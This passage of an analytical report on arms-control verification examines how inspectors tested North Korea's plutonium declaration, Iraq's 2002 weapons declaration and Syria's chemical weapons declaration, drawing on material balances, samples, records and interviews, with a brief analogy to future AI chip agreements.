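| Albright | 6 to 13 kg | half to all of the core, unloaded in 1989 |
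| US intelligence, as reported by Lewis | 8 to 9 kg | some or all of the core, unloaded in 1989 |

To produce 14 kilograms by 1989, the upper end of Albright's range, the reactor would have had to operate at full power about 55 per cent of the time since it started. American officials said it had worked poorly for its first year and a half. If the operators had unloaded only half the core, taking the rods with the highest burn-up first, the reactor would have needed to run only 35 to 40 per cent of the time, which fits those reports better.

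The evidence for a large unloading was circumstantial, because the shutdown showed only that North Korea could have removed the fuel. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the judgement that the country probably had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Albright himself warned that the estimates might be too high, since no analyst would want to underestimate how much plutonium North Korea had.

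### Two suspected waste stores and the refused inspection

The best remaining evidence was probably in the waste. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, the declared 90 grams would have left about 18 cubic metres, while the 6 to 13 kilograms Albright estimated would have left 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres.

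Satellite images from the United States showed two places at Yongbyon where North Korea might have put the waste. One was a building about 150 metres east of the reprocessing plant. Early images showed two storeys, and later ones showed only one, because workers had piled earth around the lower floor. Trenches between the building and the plant suggested that workers had laid pipes there.

The other was an open-air site whose layout resembled a waste store near Baghdad that the IAEA knew well. Workers had covered the site with earth, removed the road and planted trees and shrubs. The nearby waste site that North Korea had declared was new and hardly used.

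Two IAEA officials had visited the building in September 1992, before they saw the images that revealed its lower floor. Albright describes the trip in *Presentations by David Albright* (Albright and Wolfsthal), a record of two talks from 2000. The hosts first took the officials to a coal plant and let them into the building only after a weekend's wait. The officials had to leave their instruments at a checkpoint. Inside they saw a single storey holding military equipment, and they noticed that somebody had recently moved the earth around the building.

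North Korea had earlier offered to show any site, but that offer no longer applied when Blix asked to go back and take samples. On 9 February 1993 he formally requested a special inspection of both places, the first the IAEA had requested at an undeclared site. North Korea refused. After seeing the images in a closed session, the Board of Governors called on North Korea on 25 February to give access without delay.

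North Korea said both places were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. In statements reprinted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it accused the United States of fabricating the intelligence, argued that opening one military site would lead to demands for another, and complained that nobody was inspecting American nuclear bases in South Korea. The United States and South Korea had also resumed a large annual military exercise, which North Korea called a rehearsal for nuclear war.

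The fear of exposing military secrets to an enemy was a real obstacle, and Blix offered to discuss arrangements to protect them, but he did not accept that putting military equipment on a site exempted it from inspection. IAEA officials pointed out that their doubts had started with their own samples and information from North Korea, several months before the satellite images arrived. Even if the images had been misleading, the plutonium and the waste would still not have matched.

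On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. It still refused the special inspection. According to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), inspectors who returned in August could do only part of their work.

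### How the 1994 unloading destroyed evidence

The fuel still in the reactor was another way to test the declaration. If the declaration was true, nearly all of that fuel had been there since 1986. If North Korea had secretly replaced the core in 1989, the fuel was only about five years old.

The average burn-up of the whole core might not have settled the question. Albright's middle estimate of it would fit a reactor that had run at full power for about 40 per cent of the time since 1986, or about 65 per cent of the time since 1989. Measuring individual rods could have revealed more, but only if inspectors knew where each rod had been in the core. Fuel at the centre has several times the burn-up of fuel near the edge, so a rod with moderate burn-up might have spent eight years near the edge or five years closer to the centre. The IAEA therefore wanted to choose a few hundred rods from known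 positions and keep them for measurement.

In April 1994 North Korea shut the reactor down to refuel it. On 12 May it told the IAEA that it had already started to remove the fuel. It then let inspectors watch but not select rods, and offered to let them take samples once the rods were in the storage pond. The IAEA declined because inspectors would not know where in the core those rods had come from.

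North Korea had said that unloading the fuel would take two months, but it removed nearly all of it in about one, working around the clock with an extra machine that Western intelligence had not known about. On 27 May Blix reported that almost half the fuel was out. He wrote that the chance to select rods would be lost "within days", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium*. The UN Security Council said it was gravely concerned and urged North Korea to follow the IAEA's requirements. On 2 June Blix told the Council that it was too late.

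According to Hansard, a British minister told the House of Lords that Blix saw no technical or safety reason why North Korea had to start the unloading in May, and that he believed the operators could have stopped it at any time.

North Korea gave its side in two telexes, which the IAEA circulated as *Communications Dated 2 and 6 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). It claimed a "unique status" because it had suspended its withdrawal from the NPT, and said that this status did not allow inspections to test whether its initial report was complete. It also denied destroying any evidence, saying that operators were putting 40 rods from four fuel channels into each basket and recording the channels and the order of the rods, and that IAEA inspectors were confirming these records every day. It said that once the dispute was over, anyone could work out where each rod had been.

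The IAEA objected that it would have to rely on operators' records that it could not verify. Blix reported that later measurements would have "no practical value" because it would also be impossible to reconstruct how the rods had been arranged in the core. North Korea replied that it had suggested checking the rods during refuelling in February 1993, and that the IAEA had then said this would not resolve the inconsistencies. Even if that was true, North Korea wanted the rods to prove its case, yet unloaded them in a way that the inspectors said would make them useless for that purpose.

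More of the evidence disappeared afterwards. Between 1996 and 2000, an American team sealed the rods in steel canisters because the rods' metal casing was corroding in the pond. Jon Wolfsthal, who had followed the work while at the US Department of Energy, said in 2000 that the team had tried to keep track of which basket each rod came from, while North Korea kept trying to mix them up. He thought some of the history had been lost, but did not know whether enough remained to reconstruct the rest. In 2003 North Korea reprocessed the rods.

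### Why the figure is still unsettled

The United States chose to stop North Korea from producing more plutonium before resolving the questions about its past production. Under the Agreed Framework, which the two countries signed in October 1994, North Korea froze its plants at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. The IAEA would be able to check the initial report only when a significant part of the reactor project was complete. Fischer wrote in 1997 that this would take at least five to seven years, and that the United States had in effect decided to accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated.

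The choice was defensible because the fuel removed in 1994 contained an estimated 25 kilograms of plutonium, almost twice the upper end of Albright's estimate of what North Korea had already separated. But the check never took place. The freeze collapsed at the end of 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret uranium enrichment programme (Carlson, 2020, *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*). North Korea ordered the inspectors out and announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT.

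The question came up again in 2008, when North Korea declared 37 kilograms of plutonium and handed over thousands of pages of reactor records during a new round of talks. It still denied separating any significant amount before 2003. American officials who had begun reading the records found no evidence that it had secretly separated plutonium earlier. Albright, whose 1994 estimate had allowed for as much as 13 kilograms, told reporters that the records were consistent with one another and would have been extremely hard to forge.

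The records support North Korea's account of the reactor, but they do not explain the samples. The 1992 declaration could be accurate only if the different isotopes and the separation dates of 1989 and 1991 had an innocent explanation. However, the samples do not show that the hidden amount was large. North Korea could have run several small campaigns, lied about them, and still had too little plutonium for a bomb. The waste sites might have shown whether the amount was large or small, but North Korea never opened them to sampling.

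The uncertainty has carried over into later estimates. Lewis put North Korea's total plutonium production at 30 to 50 kilograms if it had reprocessed only the fuel unloaded in 1994 and 2005, and at 40 to 60 if it had also run a large secret reprocessing campaign around 1990. North Korea ended all cooperation with the IAEA in April 2009, before the agency could verify the initial report.

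## Iraq, 2002: a declaration inspectors could neither confirm nor disprove

On 7 December 2002 Iraq gave UN inspectors an 11,807-page declaration in which it said it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had made chemical and biological weapons before 1991, and said it had since destroyed whatever it had not handed over. But it had done much of this in secret and could show few records, so the inspectors could not prove that weapons remained or that they were gone. After the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, an American-led team searched the country and concluded that Iraq's weapons capability had essentially ended in 1991, and that Iraq had lied about part of the destruction.

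### The declarations of 1991 to 1998

After the Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, under international supervision. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The economic sanctions the Council had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait would stay in place until Iraq complied.

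In its initial declarations, sent on 18 April 1991, Iraq reported chemical weapons and missiles but denied having any biological or nuclear weapons programme. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology of the inspections, officials had decided to report only their least modern weapons. According to *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, inspectors could ask Iraq about what it had declared, compare the answers and often uncover more. For anything undeclared, they had to start from intelligence reports, suppliers' information and searches for documents.

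In early July 1991 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industries, ordered the destruction of weapons and related items. By Iraq's account, its staff then destroyed bombs, warheads, missiles, and stocks of chemical and biological agents without telling the inspectors, which broke the requirement for international supervision. Iraq said it had wanted to get rid of things that would "complicate matters" with UNSCOM. Inspectors later concluded that the aim was to stop them from forming a full picture of the programmes. Iraq also said it had destroyed most of the documents.

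Iraq hid its biological programme for four years. Staff converted the main production plant, Al Hakam, to civilian work, and in 1992 Iraq claimed to have had only a defensive programme. By early 1995 UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence against that claim. On 1 July Iraq admitted to producing biological agents on a large scale but denied putting them into weapons. Kamel defected to Jordan in August, and Iraqi officials then led inspectors to Kamel's chicken farm, where they found boxes of weapons documents. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

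Iraq wrote new declarations in 1996 and 1997, but UNSCOM said the biological ones were too poor to form a baseline from. The inspectors left in December 1998, hours before American and British air strikes. In January 1999 UNSCOM sent the Security Council a list of unresolved issues. In March a UN panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", though important questions remained.

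*An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002), by the British government's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), describes gaps in Iraq's account of its weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Inspectors had been unable to account for up to 360 tonnes of chemical agent, up to 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make such agents, and more than 30,000 munitions. They also could not account for enough growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, to produce over three times the anthrax Iraq had declared. The 360 tonnes were about a tenth of the chemical agent Iraq admitted making. All these figures came from subtracting what inspectors could confirm from what Iraq had once made or bought, not from observing a stockpile.

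### What resolution 1441 demanded

On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration". Iraq had to describe all aspects of its weapons programmes, including the precise locations of any weapons, agents and equipment. It also had to declare its other chemical, biological and nuclear work, even if it considered that work civilian.

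Under paragraph 4 of the resolution, "false statements or omissions" in the declaration and failure to cooperate fully would constitute a "further material breach" of Iraq's obligations. A material breach is a violation serious enough to put the agreement itself in question, in this case the 1991 ceasefire. The Council had found Iraq in material breach several times before, and one such finding preceded air strikes in January 1993. Britain's representative described the resolution as a final opportunity for Iraq. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, the American representative said that nothing in the resolution prevented a member state from enforcing earlier resolutions.

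Paragraph 4 set no minimum size for an omission, so a wrong figure for anthrax made in 1991 fell under the same words as a hidden store of weapons in 2002. But the word "and" joined omissions to a failure to cooperate, which let a government argue that a faulty declaration was not enough on its own. In their 2003 draft of a second resolution, the United States and Britain accused Iraq of both. The draft, published by CBS News, refers to a declaration "containing false statements and omissions" and to Iraq's failure to comply and cooperate.

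### What was in the 11,807 pages

Most of the declaration was old. Hans Blix, who had left the IAEA and was leading UNMOVIC, traced its weapons sections to documents that Iraq had submitted years earlier (Blix, 2002, *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*). British analysts also compared the declaration with those documents.

| Part | Main source | What was new |
|---|---|---|
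| Biological | Declaration of September 1997 | A list of 40 further sites, described as unconnected with weapons |
| Chemical | Declaration of June 1996, with updates | More explanation of what had become of the raw chemicals |
| Missiles | Declaration of 1996, with updates | Projects begun since the inspectors left |
| Nuclear | Declaration of 1998 | A longer summary and a volume on activities since 1991 |

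The biological part still had typing errors from 1997. British intelligence had reported in November that Iraq meant to overload the inspectors with paper. Blix was more understanding about the repetition, telling reporters that nobody could put together 10,000 pages in a month without using old material, but he objected to the lack of evidence. Iraq knew from the two 1999 reports which questions were open, and it had answered almost none of them.

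One omission looked deliberate. In February 1999 Iraq had given the UN panel a table showing that it had imported some 650 kilograms of bacterial growth media, enough for about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Iraq included the same submission in the new declaration but left out the table, and the pages had been renumbered. The inspectors still had the original, so they knew about the import. Iraq's foreign minister replied that Iraq had declared all its imports of growth media, but Blix did not accept this statement as evidence.

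A declaration could still lead to disarmament when the items existed and inspectors could examine them, as with the Al Samoud 2 missile. Iraq declared the missile, and Iraq's own test data included a flight of 183 kilometres. UNMOVIC asked a panel of experts to assess it, ruled that it exceeded the 150-kilometre limit, and told Iraq to destroy it. Iraq began to do so on 1 March 2003.

### The anthrax account

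Iraq and UNMOVIC gave different figures at almost every step of the material balance for anthrax.

| | Iraq's declaration | UNMOVIC's assessment, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 1989 and 1990 | 8,445 litres | Credible for 1990 |
| Made in January 1991 | None | About 7,000 litres |
| In bulk storage after filling weapons | About 3,400 litres | About 10,000 litres |
| Where it was during the Gulf War | Al Hakam | Sites away from Al Hakam |
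| What happened to it | Destroyed at Al Hakam in July and August 1991 | Probably not destroyed there |
| Left in 2003 | None | About 10,000 litres "may still exist" |

UNSCOM had first estimated how much anthrax Iraq could have made. Iraq's fermenters, the tanks used to grow bacteria, could have produced 22,000 to 39,000 litres, and the missing growth media would have been enough for 15,000 to 25,000. These were upper limits. By its own account, Iraq had used the same kind of equipment to make some 19,000 litres of botulinum toxin, and any time a fermenter spent on the toxin was not available for anthrax. Inspectors had used South Africa's operating records to establish when its plant was running, but Iraq said it had destroyed its production records, so UNSCOM could not tell how far actual production had fallen short of the limits.

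UNMOVIC narrowed the range by looking at particular weeks. UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax in two fermenters and a storage tank at a vaccine plant in Al Daura, where Iraq denied making it. The 1990 annual report from Al Hakam, which inspectors considered genuine, supported Iraq's figure for that year and contained no sign of anthrax production at the vaccine plant. UNMOVIC therefore thought the plant had made the anthrax in the first half of January 1991, just before the war. A senior scientist there confirmed that the fermenters had been running, though he could not say what was in them.

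Together the two plants could have made about 7,000 litres in those two weeks. That would have used 140 kilograms of yeast extract, less than the 167 kilograms Iraq had declared lost or stolen. Other information, which UNMOVIC did not publish in detail, also pointed to 7,000 litres of undeclared agent. With the 3,400 litres Iraq said it had in storage, the total would be 10,400 litres, close to UNMOVIC's figure for the anthrax stored away from Al Hakam. Iraq was also developing aircraft spray tanks that would have needed over 24,000 litres, which gave it a reason to make more.

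The estimate of production was careful, but the reasoning about destruction was weaker. UNSCOM had found live anthrax at the disposal site Iraq named, but could not tell from the samples how much Iraq destroyed there or when. UNMOVIC pointed out that Iraq had ordered dangerous materials out of its weapons plants before the war. It thought Iraq was unlikely to have brought anthrax back to Al Hakam in July 1991, when staff were removing traces of weapons work in case inspectors came. It concluded that the declared destruction there had probably not happened, and that there was a "strong presumption" that 10,000 litres had survived.

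The second conclusion does not follow from the first, because Iraq could have lied about the place and still have destroyed the anthrax somewhere else. UNMOVIC partly allowed for this by asking Iraq for proof if the destruction had taken place later than declared.

Some gaps also became less important over time. UNMOVIC considered that any botulinum toxin left from 1991 would no longer be active, so unaccounted-for toxin mattered mainly as a clue to how Iraq had used its fermenters. Anthrax spores, however, could survive for 15 years in liquid if properly stored, and indefinitely if dried.

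### The Air Force document

In 1998 an UNSCOM inspector found a document in a safe at Iraqi Air Force headquarters that recorded the bombs used in the war with Iran. Iraqi officials took it from her. Iraq handed it to UNMOVIC in late 2002, separately from the declaration.

Iraq had produced or bought more than 30,000 aerial bombs for chemical or biological use. UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of about 12,000, most of them empty. Iraq's account of the rest depended on its claim that the air force had used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988. The document put the number at about 13,000. If the lower figure was right, some 6,500 bombs had not been dropped on Iran, and Iraq had not otherwise accounted for them. They would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, a quarter of what Iraq admitted making.

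On 19 December Blix hoped the document might help settle the balance, but by 9 January he had concluded that it would not. Iraq said that one of its officers had compiled the document in 1995 and that it left out three air bases because their records had been destroyed when the bases were occupied in 1991. This would close the gap only if the three bases had used a third of all the chemical bombs dropped in the war. That is possible, but the records that could have confirmed it were the ones Iraq said were lost. UNMOVIC was still reviewing the explanation in March.

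Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Security Council on 27 January that without evidence to the contrary, "we must assume that these quantities are now unaccounted for". The Los Angeles Times' report on the briefing, *‘Damning Portrait’ of Arms Programs*, said a document showed that Iraq had produced 6,500 bombs and not accounted for them. But the document recorded bombs used, and the 6,500 was the difference between two Iraqi figures, one of which might have been wrong.

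### How the same gaps led to different judgements

According to Blix, most questions remained open because Iraq had offered no supporting evidence, but on a few, including anthrax, the inspectors had information that appeared to contradict Iraq. He told the Council in December that UNMOVIC could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's statements. In January he told it that the 1999 reports on unresolved issues contained no claim that weapons remained, but did not rule it out.

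The inspectors' findings in Iraq mostly agreed with its claim to have no weapons. By late January they had made about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites, and Iraq had let them into every site they asked to see. On 14 February UNMOVIC reported that the samples it had screened were consistent with Iraq's declarations. In March Blix said that inspectors had found no underground plants or stores for chemical or biological weapons, according to CNN (2003).

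There were exceptions. Inspectors found some empty chemical rocket warheads in a bunker built after 1991, and about 3,000 pages of documents, many on uranium enrichment, in a scientist's home. Iraq said that it had overlooked the warheads and that staff sometimes took papers home. Blix thought the warheads might be leftovers or part of something larger that inspectors had not found. Iraq also named only some 400 people who had worked on its weapons programmes, although UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500.

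Iraqi officials argued that nobody had found any weapons and that Iraq should be presumed innocent. Blix (2003), in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, answered that a court may acquit a person accused of having illegal weapons for lack of evidence, but that a state which has used such weapons must present "solid evidence" if it wants others to trust that they are gone. The state has the archives, budgets and staff, and inspectors do not. He said UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had weapons nor that it had none.

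ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, also asked Iraq for evidence. At a press briefing on 19 December (IAEA, 2002), he complained that the declaration gave no details of Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which can be used in uranium enrichment. In January he was more restrained than Blix and asked for more time. His agency had a firmer starting point because by 1994 it had removed from Iraq all the weapons-usable nuclear material it knew of, and in 1999 it had reported no sign that meaningful amounts remained. Even British analysts considered the nuclear part of the declaration largely accurate for the years before 1991.

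In September 2002 the British government publicly stated that Iraq had usable chemical and biological weapons and had recently produced more. British analysts used those claims as one of the tests of Iraq's declaration. They judged it "neither current, accurate, nor complete", partly because Iraq had not answered the September claims, and observed that there was no evidence that the biological programme had ended. Iraq could hardly have passed that test without admitting to weapons it did not have.

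The American government went furthest in treating the gaps as proof. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, warned the Security Council of "tens of thousands of teaspoons" of anthrax and said of the discrepancy, "This is evidence, not conjecture. This is true" (reprinted in Fox News, 2015). The discrepancy was evidence that Iraq's account was false or incomplete, but it could not show that any anthrax still existed.

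### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned people who had worked on the weapons. In its October 2004 report, the group concluded that Iraq's capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991" and that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended. The group also confirmed much of what the inspectors had suspected about the anthrax.

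The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* concludes that Iraq probably never declared thousands of litres of biological warfare (BW) agent. A former member of the programme said that staff had made undeclared anthrax with about 550 kilograms of growth media that Iraq had declared lost. Another Iraqi source confirmed that the vaccine plant had made anthrax and that Al Hakam had kept working until the day before the war.

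Iraq probably destroyed the undeclared anthrax in 1991 as well. Rihab Taha, the scientist who had run Al Hakam, told interrogators that her staff took anthrax from the plant in April 1991 and kept it in a bungalow near a presidential palace at Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad. The Washington Times (2005) reports that later that year they treated it with chemicals to kill it and poured it out on ground surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks. Another scientist said that Iraq had destroyed three tonnes at Al Aziziyah, and there was also an account of tanks emptied in the desert near Nibai.

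When Iraq admitted to the biological programme in 1995, the people involved chose not to mention these places. They said this was mainly because they were afraid to tell the regime's officials that they had dumped anthrax within sight of a presidential palace. The survey group could not establish how many senior officials knew, so some of the people who signed or defended Iraq's declaration may have believed it.

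The survey group judged it very unlikely that Iraq had kept any undeclared anthrax until 2003, but it relied on what a handful of former staff said and had no physical evidence that all of the anthrax was gone. The question remained unresolved even with the whole country under occupation.

### Why Iraq could not clear itself

Inspectors could not search all of Iraq, so they tested its claim to have no weapons by checking its account of its past weapons. They assumed that the account's accuracy would indicate whether the claim was true. The claim was largely true even though the account was partly false. The inspectors were right to reject the account, but several governments wrongly concluded that Iraq still had the weapons.

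Inspectors had good reason to be suspicious. Between 1991 and 1995 Iraq had also denied having a biological programme and shown them plants doing civilian work, and the denial was a lie. In 2002 the access Iraq gave inspectors and the civilian plants they saw looked much the same. UNMOVIC noted that Iraq had needed only two years to build Al Hakam and produce over 27,000 litres of biological agents, and nobody had inspected the country for almost four years.

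By 2003 Iraq could not easily repair its account, because it had destroyed weapons without witnesses, and most of the evidence with them. One example is the R-400, a bomb that Iraq had filled with chemical and biological agents. Iraq had raised its declared production from 1,200 to 1,550, and at least 300 remained unaccounted for. It said it had melted down surplus and rejected bombs, but R-400s did not appear in the only document it produced. In February 2003 it started digging at the range where it had blown up other R-400s. By 3 March it had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and over 250 fragments. UNMOVIC doubted that this would settle the matter, because the base plates of the biological and chemical versions were identical and nobody knew how many bombs Iraq had made.

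Other evidence had disappeared through ordinary use. Inspectors wanted to work out how many special missile warheads Iraq could have built from its imported metal rings. Iraq had used about half of the several thousand rings in Al Samoud 2 missiles while the inspectors were away, and UNMOVIC concluded that an accurate count was no longer possible.

The requirement to produce evidence is therefore harder to meet for a state that did not keep records. South Africa could show records of dismantling its bombs, and inspectors could still weigh the uranium from them. Iraq's anthrax, once deactivated and poured away, left little for inspectors to measure. UNMOVIC listed what Iraq could do to resolve each issue, so that Iraq would not face new demands after meeting the first ones. But UNMOVIC accepted that it was often hard to list every way to settle an issue, and for some issues Iraq may have had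 nothing left to offer except witnesses. Iraq had not made them easy to interview. By late January, all 11 people UNMOVIC had asked to interview in Baghdad would speak only at the government's monitoring office or with an Iraqi official present.

The penalty in resolution 1441 probably did little to encourage honesty about the past. A truthful declaration in December 2002 would have complied with the resolution, but Iraq would have had to admit, while Washington was preparing for war, that it had misled the UN for seven years after its supposed confession. Iraq instead repeated its old story, which was a breach. The American and British charge of false statements was therefore correct about the anthrax, although Iraq had no stockpile. An agreement on AI chips would have the same problem if it punished a late correction as severely as a hidden data centre.

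UNMOVIC wrote that where an issue proved impossible to resolve, continued monitoring could partly compensate. Blix described this monitoring as a form of containment, because regular inspections without notice would make it harder for Iraq to use or rebuild anything it had kept. Inspectors could do this without settling how much anthrax Iraq had made in January 1991. The invasion ended UNMOVIC's inspections after less than four months.

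## Syria, 2013: a chemical weapons declaration still being corrected in 2026

In 2013 Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from its weapons programme, and other countries later destroyed everything it handed over. OPCW inspectors never accepted that the declaration was complete, and they questioned the government for more than ten years. In that time Syria amended the declaration some 20 times, and the OPCW found that Syrian forces were still using sarin and chlorine. In May 2026, 17 months after President Bashar al-Assad fell, inspectors working with his successors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

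### A declaration made in weeks

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than 1,000 people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. Syria's government denied responsibility and blamed rebels. According to an AFP report in the Hindustan Times, it then agreed under Russian and American pressure to give up its chemical weapons, to avert threatened air strikes.

Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, 24 days after the attack. The same day, the United States and Russia agreed that Syria should hand over a full list of its weapons within a week. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, adopted a decision on eliminating the programme on 27 September. The Convention did not take effect for Syria until 14 October.

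Syria declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and 27 production facilities. Ships carried the chemicals abroad in 2014. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report covering the period to 23 May, the states that received the chemicals have destroyed all of them. The OPCW has also verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

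There was a good case for speed because Syria was at war, and somebody could use the chemicals as long as they stayed in the country. But the timetable left no time to check whether the list was complete before destruction began. Inspectors in South Africa spent two years on the operating records while the uranium stayed in place, whereas those in Syria had to reconstruct the programme while workers were taking it apart. The haste also gave the government an excuse, since officials who had only weeks to compile a list might honestly have forgotten a building or miscounted a store.

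Syria and the OPCW destroyed the declared chemicals, which as far as anyone knows made up most of a large arsenal. But this did not show whether the declaration was complete. Once they were all gone, any chemical weapon that turned up had to be one that Syria had left out in 2013 or made since.

### How the Declaration Assessment Team worked

In 2014 the Declaration Assessment Team (DAT), part of the OPCW's staff (the Technical Secretariat), began to go through the gaps with Syrian officials. It recorded each gap or contradiction it could not resolve as an "outstanding issue" and asked Syria to explain it. If Syria admitted an omission, it amended the declaration, and the team checked the new version. The team could not write the amendment itself, because the Convention requires the state to make the declaration and the Secretariat to verify it.

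The team used samples, interviews and documents, and compared the declared chemicals with the declared munitions. Chemical agents break down over time, but some of their breakdown products last much longer. If inspectors find an agent or its breakdown products in samples from a place where the state has declared none, the state has to explain how they got there.

Work on some corroded barrels that inspectors found buried in the soil shows how slow this process can be. Inspectors sampled the barrels in August 2025, and laboratories detected a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. The OPCW sent Syria a summary of the results on 8 January 2026. Three days later inspectors took four more samples from the barrels' contents, and these revealed a second agent. Syria received a summary of those results on 11 May, nine months after the first sampling.

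Interviews and documents help inspectors learn what samples cannot show, such as who ordered a batch, where it went and how much there was. Under Assad, both came from the government under investigation, a problem inspectors had also faced in Iraq. Each kind of evidence is much less useful without the other, because an interview helps most when inspectors can compare it with a document the witness has not seen.

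A state that makes tonnes of sarin for war needs bombs, rockets or shells to carry it, and a state that builds such bombs needs agent to fill them. If the declared amounts of agent and munitions do not match, the state has probably left out agent or munitions, or has used some of them. Even a few empty bombs can imply a lot of missing agent. UNMOVIC's figures for Iraq imply about 150 kilograms of agent per bomb. If Syria's bombs held as much, the 42 empty ones it destroyed in August 2026 would have needed more than six tonnes, which is a large amount of nerve agent but only half a per cent of the declared chemicals.

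One issue concerned a production facility that Syria had declared as never used to make chemical weapons. In 2020 the team reviewed the samples and other material it had collected since 2014 and concluded that nerve agent had been produced or filled into weapons there. The OPCW asked Syria to declare the types and quantities, but did not get the answer it needed to close the issue. Syria also refused a visa to one of the team's experts in 2021, and the consultations stalled. In July 2025 the OPCW's Director-General spoke of "11 years of obstruction by the former regime" (*Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(c)*, 2025).

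### Twenty amendments and 26 issues

The Syrian Network for Human Rights, or SNHR, counts 20 amendments by October 2024, in which Syria acknowledged parts of the programme that it had not disclosed before. By then the team had also raised 26 issues. (It is a coincidence that Syria had declared 26 locations.)

Accounts differ on how many issues were still open. SNHR describes all 26 as unresolved, as does the United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*, a summary of a Security Council meeting in September 2025. The OPCW gives more exact figures. Syria and the Secretariat have resolved 7 of the 26 issues it has reported since 2014, which leaves 19. The OPCW says these 19 may involve large quantities of chemical agent and munitions that Syria did not declare or that inspectors could not verify.

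A state that corrects its declaration is not necessarily cheating. South Africa's uranium total also rose after its first declaration, and nobody took the increase as evidence of cheating. Syria's amendments were different because they added whole elements of the programme. Each one made the declaration more accurate but also gave inspectors a reason to doubt the rest of it. Twenty such corrections in about ten years suggest that the government disclosed things only when it had to, although poor record-keeping could explain some of them.

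The number of open issues is a poor measure of how much is hidden. One issue may concern a few kilograms of an old research chemical, while another may concern several hundred bombs. Finding a weapon may not close an issue, because inspectors still need to know how many others there were.

### The attacks and the suspension of Syria's rights

In March 2017 three attacks, two of them involving sarin, hit the town of Ltamenah. OPCW investigators later traced all three to the Syrian air force. Syria had supposedly given up all its sarin three years earlier. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that Syria had either left some sarin out of its declaration or started making it again.

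In a material balance, the first of these failures is an error in the opening stock and the second is an addition that Syria did not report. The OPCW could not tell from the attacks which had happened, but either would have been a breach, so it did not need to decide before it acted.

On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used in the attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still held, and resolve every outstanding issue in its initial declaration. Syria did none of these. On 21 April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties, in which all members sit, suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote. AFP described the step as unprecedented.

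The demand covered chlorine too, but only chlorine that Syria held for prohibited purposes. Sarin has almost no lawful use, so a state has to account for any it holds, but chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical. A chlorine cylinder at a waterworks is exempt, even if it is identical to one meant to be dropped from a helicopter as a chemical weapon. Inspectors cannot tell the two apart by testing the contents, so they have to look at where the cylinder is, who controls it and what equipment is with it.

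According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, a Polish analysis, OPCW investigators had by January 2026 issued five reports identifying who was responsible for seven chemical attacks. They found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, and that Islamic State had used sulphur mustard. In 2023 OPCW member states voted for collective measures to stop the transfer of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria, citing its continued possession and use of chemical weapons and its failure to submit a complete declaration. Despite this pressure, Syria did not provide the missing information while Assad was in power.

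### Objections from Damascus and Moscow

Assad's government denied the attacks and treated the penalties as a campaign by hostile states. Its foreign ministry said the vote on transfers reflected "Western hatred towards developing countries", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Damascus 'Rejects' Watchdog Vote Curbing Chemical Exports to Syria*. Western countries had led the case against the government, and some had bombed it, but that did not explain the traces in the samples or supply the figures the inspectors had asked for.

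Russia's objections were more detailed, and it kept making them after Assad fell. In the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a September Security Council meeting, the Russian delegate said that the Secretariat had politicised the issue for more than ten years and dragged it out to put pressure on Damascus. He also argued that armed groups had held large parts of Syria during the war, that some of them had used chemical weapons, and that the OPCW had no clear evidence for blaming its discoveries on the former government.

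The second argument has some force. The OPCW found that Islamic State had used sulphur mustard, and a store in a region that changed hands several times could have had more than one owner. Syria's new leaders also fought Assad, so they have a political interest in blaming him for the finds. The argument is weaker for aerial bombs, because the armed groups had no air force to drop them. It also matters less to the declaration than to a criminal trial. Syria has to declare any chemical weapon on its territory, whoever left it there, and inspectors can ask for a correction without first identifying the owner.

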